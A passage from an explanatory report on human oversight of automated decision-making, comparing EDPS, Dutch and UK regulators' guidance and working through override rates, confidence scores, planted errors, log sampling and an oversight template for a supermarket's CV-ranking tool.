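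The authorities also differ on how much an overseer should see. The Dutch authority wants overseers to be able to consider facts the algorithm lacks, and warns that a decision may otherwise count as solely automated. In its example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a human notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. The EDPS wants screens to hide sensitive data the review does not need. Extra facts helped the child-welfare screeners but seem to have misled many bail judges, and the Danish recruiters who improved on their tool could not see applicants' gender. A deployer should therefore test whether a fact improves decisions before adding it to the screen.

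Record-keeping is a harder problem. The EDPS wants organisations to record and analyse every override, and the ICO wants a record of how a person was involved in each decision, but the Dutch authority warns that monitoring can discourage overseers from questioning the algorithm. This happened in Poland, where employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result but rarely did. A handbook told them that the system recorded every change, and a trainer advised them not to correct the result "because the Ministry will check it". Organisations could make disagreement less conspicuous by logging acceptances in the same detail as overrides and examining samples of both.

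The Dutch authority says that no single review time suits every decision. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift but suggests no number. That flexibility is sensible, but it gives the supermarket chain from earlier sections no official reason to think that 36 seconds per application is too short.

### The evidence behind the EDPS's checklist

The EDPS does not rank its measures, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

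| Measure | Evidence that it helps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Workload quotas | Good evidence that time matters, none for a particular quota | The limit becomes a target |
| Override frequency | Can reveal that nobody intervenes, but not whether overrides are right | Needless overrides |
| Confidence scores | Weak and mixed | Less scrutiny of confident errors |
| Two independent overseers | Mixed | Shared blind spots at twice the cost |
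| Rotation | Indirect | Loss of experience |
| Practice without AI | Mixed | Worse decisions in the practice cases |
| Injected anomalies | Strong for measuring attention, less clear for improving it | Staff learn to recognise the fakes |
| Sampled logs | Strong for finding patterns, if someone can establish the right answer | Harm has already happened |

A workload quota does not ensure that each case gets enough time. A recruiter limited to 300 applications a day could still rush through them all in a morning. A deployer could base the quota on a test of several review times, as suggested earlier. The EDPS also recommends that overseers do no other work while overseeing. This would help with interruptions but is difficult where the overseer is the doctor or recruiter who uses the system.

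Rotation is meant to stop overseers from becoming habituated. In Anthropic's test, people refused the dangerous command less often later in a session, which supports breaks within a shift more than a new job every few months. Rotation also takes experienced people out of the role, and the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong advice about mammograms. The EDPS describes a separate proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to rotate auditors so that they do not become too close to the organisation they supervise, but that reason does not apply to a recruiter checking CVs.

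### Why the override rate needs a detection rate beside it

The EDPS suggests error detection and override frequency as performance indicators, and a deployer needs both. If *e* is the system's error rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-override rate, then:

override rate = *e* × *D* + (1 − *e*) × *F*

The random and discerning overseers in the earlier example had the same override rate because different values of *D* and *F* can give the same total.

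The same equation shows why a change in the override rate is hard to interpret. If overrides fall after a software update, the tool may have improved, or the recruiters may have begun to trust it too much. The Dutch authority sensibly treats the rate as a starting point for investigation.

The formula also gives the employer an easy way to estimate false overrides. If a panel finds that 2% of recommendations are wrong, and recruiters catch 80% of planted errors and override 3% of all recommendations, then correct catches account for 1.6 of those 3 percentage points. The other 1.4 points must be overrides of correct recommendations, which make up 98% of the total, so *F* is about 1.4% (0.014 / 0.98). This works only if recruiters catch real errors about as often as planted ones, so the employer should also check some real overrides.

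### Confidence scores and second overseers

The EDPS recommends showing overseers how confident a system is in each output. In support, it cites the experiment in which wrong suggestions misled 27 radiologists, but that experiment did not test whether showing confidence helps. In the knee-scan study, clinicians still did worse with the AI when it showed very low confidence. Simple, reassuring information can even make bad advice more persuasive. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS also cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong recommendations came with limited but easily understood explanations.

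A score is most useful if it directs attention to the likely errors. Suppose a recruiter has ten hours to review 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. At 36 seconds each, the recruiter catches 40% of the errors, or eight. Now suppose the tool flags 100 recommendations as doubtful. The recruiter spends two minutes on each of these, leaving about 27 seconds for each of the others, and the detection rate rises to 70% for the flagged recommendations and falls to 35% for the rest.

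| Errors among the 100 flagged | Errors caught there | Errors caught elsewhere | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 8.4 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| 2 of 20 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 7.7 |

Good flags let the recruiter catch three more errors in the same time, but flags no better than chance leave the recruiter slightly worse off than with no flags at all. A provider should therefore show that its scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of recommendations with 90% confidence are right, and check this separately for different groups of applicants.

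The way a system presents its output also affects how people interpret it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that a bare score of 0.5 means little to most people, and that a red score can suggest guilt. Telling a recruiter that about one in eight recommendations like this one is wrong would give them a clearer reason to look again.

The EDPS wants more than one person to decide independently when a decision has serious consequences. Its 2025 report distinguishes between having a second overseer review the first one's decision and having two overseers work in parallel without seeing each other's answers. Reconciling parallel answers takes longer, but neither overseer can defer to the other.

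Even then, both people may miss the same errors, as with two officers checking one face match. Suppose half of a tool's errors are easy to catch and half are hard, and each overseer has a 95% chance of catching an easy error and a 25% chance of catching a hard one. One overseer would catch 60% of all errors. Two would catch almost all the easy errors but only 44% of the hard ones, or about 72% overall, compared with 84% if their misses were unrelated. A second overseer with different expertise or information might help more than one with the same training.

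The Swedish breast-screening trial, which kept a second reader only for the riskiest mammograms, is a reason not to require two reviewers for every case. An employer could likewise reserve second reviews for doubtful or high-stakes cases. It should not treat frequent agreement between reviewers as proof that their reviews are good, since both may be following the tool.

### Planted errors, practice and samples

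Airport security has a well-established version of the planted error. Software called Threat Image Projection adds an image of a weapon or other threat to the X-ray of a real bag at unpredictable intervals. The screener learns at once whether they caught it. The EDPS recommends this to keep people attentive and to train them.

Using planted errors to train staff can conflict with using them to measure oversight. Immediate feedback teaches staff what the planted errors look like, so they may catch more of them without getting better at catching real ones. Frequent planted errors can also make staff expect more mistakes and override the system more readily, including when it is right. A deployer could use one set of errors for training and keep another, without immediate feedback, for measurement.

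For systems that select people for investigation, the Dutch authority also suggests adding some randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not flag. Staff who see only flagged people can easily assume that everyone they see is suspicious, and the random additions make that assumption unsafe. A recruiter could receive a mix of high- and low-ranked applications with the scores hidden. In a fraud department, this method would subject people to scrutiny without any suspicion against them, so a first check should use only records that the agency already holds.

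The Dutch authority also proposes that overseers regularly decide cases without the algorithm, or give their own answer before seeing its output. The EDPS says seeing the advice later can reduce automation bias, though the Milan experiment with radiologists offers little support for this.

The EDPS's checklist makes a more modest recommendation, which is to test periodically how well overseers decide without AI. These tests could show whether overseers can still do the job unaided, but it is unclear from the Polish colonoscopy study whether regular practice preserves that ability. If the AI improves decisions, practising without it on new patients may harm some of them. Practising on past cases with known answers is safer, although such cases cannot test every skill.

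The EDPS gives 10% as an example of how much to sample from logs. A fixed percentage is a poor rule, because the precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of cases checked. At 10%, an employer with 500 applications would check 50. If 2% of recommendations were wrong, it would have a 36% chance of finding no errors (0.98⁵⁰). An employer with 100,000 applications would check 10,000, far more than it needs for a single overall estimate.

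The EDPS's earlier report suggests sampling more heavily where risk is high or confidence is low. This finds more errors for the same effort, but the employer must adjust for the uneven sampling before estimating the overall error rate. If half of its sample comes from the most doubtful 10% of recommendations, the unadjusted error rate will be too high.

### A template for one CV-ranking tool

Someone has to be responsible for each of these measures, and the framework by Gaube and colleagues offers a way to assign that responsibility. It came out of a summer 2025 seminar in Germany that included researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. The framework separates the task that people do with the AI from the work of overseeing it. It has three levels of oversight: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns, and compliance oversight of legal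 and contractual duties. For each level, an organisation writes down who monitors what, how they assess risk, how they decide and what they can do. One person can have a role at several levels.

Gaube and colleagues also describe three increasingly demanding aims. In a handover, a human takes control when the system fails. In error detection, the human finds and corrects wrong outputs. In synergy, people and AI do better together than either would alone. An organisation should decide which aim it has, since a recruiter who can take over during a breakdown may still be poor at noticing an unfair ranking.

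Their hiring example concerns software that scores recorded video interviews. Poor sound makes its transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager gets a warning about bad transcripts, a technician monitors benchmarks across groups, and a compliance officer assesses reports of unfairness. Filling in the template showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. But the completed example sets no measurable result for oversight, so an organisation could fill in the whole template without knowing whether anyone catches errors. It also leaves interventions largely to each person's training and discretion.

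For the supermarket chain, the task is to shortlist applicants for shop jobs. The main risks are rejecting qualified people and discriminating against some groups. The tool scores CVs and recommends whether to advance or reject each applicant, and it tends to mark down career breaks. Sixteen recruiters make the decisions and may override it without permission, but their managers judge them on how quickly they fill vacancies. The oversight part of the template, with results that trigger action, might look like this:

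| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Recruiter | Analyst who does not report to the recruitment manager | Compliance officer |
| Monitors | Each application and recommendation | Error, detection and false-override rates; selection rates by group | Complaints, missed reviews and the analyst's findings |
| Frequency | Before any decision takes effect | Monthly, and after each update | Weekly for complaints, otherwise quarterly |
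| Acts when | The recommendation contradicts the job's written requirements | Final decisions contain more errors than the tool or recruiters would make alone, or a group's results worsen by more than chance explains | A legal duty may have been broken, or a known fault remains |
| Can do | Override, or hold the decision | Change workloads, pause recommendations, ask the provider for a fix | Suspend the tool, reopen decisions, inform the provider and authorities |

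The table shows two problems that a job description could hide. First, the recruiter has a reason to accept recommendations quickly, so the managers' target has to change too. Second, suspending the tool may be impossible in practice. The chain receives 8,000 applications a week and spends 80 hours reviewing them. Reading them all without the tool, at five minutes each, would take 667 hours. Unless the chain plans a fallback, such as extending the deadline or bringing in temporary staff, the compliance officer will have the power to suspend the tool but will not dare to use it.

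### What each party should contribute

Besides testing the tool's accuracy, the software company should have recruiters use it at several review times. It should disclose how often they caught wrong rejections and wrong recommendations to advance, and how often they overrode correct recommendations. A customer could then see that recruiters caught, say, 40% of wrong rejections with 36 seconds per review and 70% with two minutes. The instructions should state who took part, how many errors they saw and which kinds of job the company did not test. They should also include examples of the tool's failures for use in training, since the EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to a system's failures reduced automation bias. The company should repeat the test after each major update, because old training may no longer fit the new system.

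The supermarket chain then has to provide the time. Spending two minutes on each application would take 267 hours a week, 187 more than now. The extra hours would require about five full-time employees. If the chain won't pay for them, it should not describe a 36-second review as equivalent to the one the provider tested. It should measure its own results, correct decisions that harmed applicants, and send the provider the figures and the types of error it found. Applicants should know whether a person considered their case and how to challenge the result.

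The chain also needs evidence that an inspector can check. The Dutch data protection authority criticised the tax authority, the Belastingdienst, because human intervention after its automated selections was not always meaningful, or because the Belastingdienst could not yet show that it was. An organisation cannot show years later that staff reviewed cases carefully if its only record is a policy telling them to.

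Regulators should collect figures that they can compare. At present they often have only organisations' descriptions of themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government study in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Those answers do not show how many errors the checks found. A useful return would include:

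- the type of decision, and what counted as an error
- the system's error rate and the overseers' detection and false-override rates, with the number of cases behind each
- how long overseers had, and whether the errors were real or planted
- results for different groups, where the numbers are large enough
- what the organisation changed after a poor result

Regulators could publish pooled results for each kind of system. An employer could then see whether its recruiters caught unusually few mistakes, and a buyer could ask a provider why its tool was harder to oversee than others. The EDPS describes a similar proposal by Laux that organisations disclose test results and say whether their oversight is genuine or symbolic. The British code of practice and the Commission's template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale could both set common definitions.

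Publication would also tempt organisations to plant errors that are easy to spot. Regulators could reduce this by supplying some of the test cases and inspecting a sample of the rest.

### Costs for small organisations

Most small firms will not need this guidance yet. The ICO reports that about 1% of small British businesses used automated decision-making in 2024, compared with 10% of large ones, and attributes the difference partly to limited money and skills. But a small firm that does use a CV-ranking tool can harm an applicant as much as a large firm can. It may have only one person in human resources, so independent second reviews, rotation and an outside audit could cost more than the tool saves.

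Suppose a firm receives 500 applications a year and the tool is wrong about 2% of them. That is about ten errors a year, far too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. The firm could instead read every application itself, which would make the estimate unnecessary. At five minutes each, this would take about 42 hours a year, probably less than a serious testing programme would.

If the firm still wants the tool, the provider should bear most of the fixed costs of testing. It could prepare test applications for all its customers and combine the results. If about 60 small employers each tested six planted errors, and recruiters caught near 80% of them, the provider could estimate the detection rate to within roughly five percentage points, even allowing for differences between recruiters. That would show how well people generally oversee the tool, but not whether a particular recruiter reads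 the applications. To check that, the firm could see whether the recruiter opens them and have someone else review a few rejections before they go out.

The EDPS says that oversight should be proportionate to risk. A firm's size should affect who does the testing and how, but it is a poor reason to accept more harm to applicants. A firm that cannot afford to review rejections could use the tool's scores to sort applications but not to decide which ones get read.

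### Systems that need constant correction

The EDPS says that a system should not go into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm. People miss errors however hard they work, and relying on people to catch them can delay repairs to the system. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many oncologists lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge its recommendations with confidence.

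The principle is sound for a system whose errors do harm before anyone can intervene. A tool that picks people for police to stop and search can lead to a humiliating search even if an officer soon realises the mistake. Other systems may need frequent correction and still be better than the alternative. The knee-scan AI was wrong on about one scan in 11, yet clinicians made far fewer mistakes with it than without it.

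Suppose a tool is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, and its overseers catch 80% of the errors but wrongly override 2.2% of the correct outputs. They will intervene about 178 times, and about 58 errors will remain, including 18 they introduced. If the same people would make only 50 errors without the tool, the organisation should not use it, but if they would make 100, the tool helps despite the frequent corrections, provided that the remaining errors are no more harmful than those people would make unaided and fall no more heavily on one group.

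The EDPS does not define "frequent", which gives managers a reason to discourage overrides if many of them could force the deployer to withdraw a system. Some Polish managers did discourage overrides, for fear of scrutiny from above. Regulators should instead require deployers to compare the performance of people using the system, people working without it and the system alone before launch, and to repeat the comparison when the system or the workload changes.
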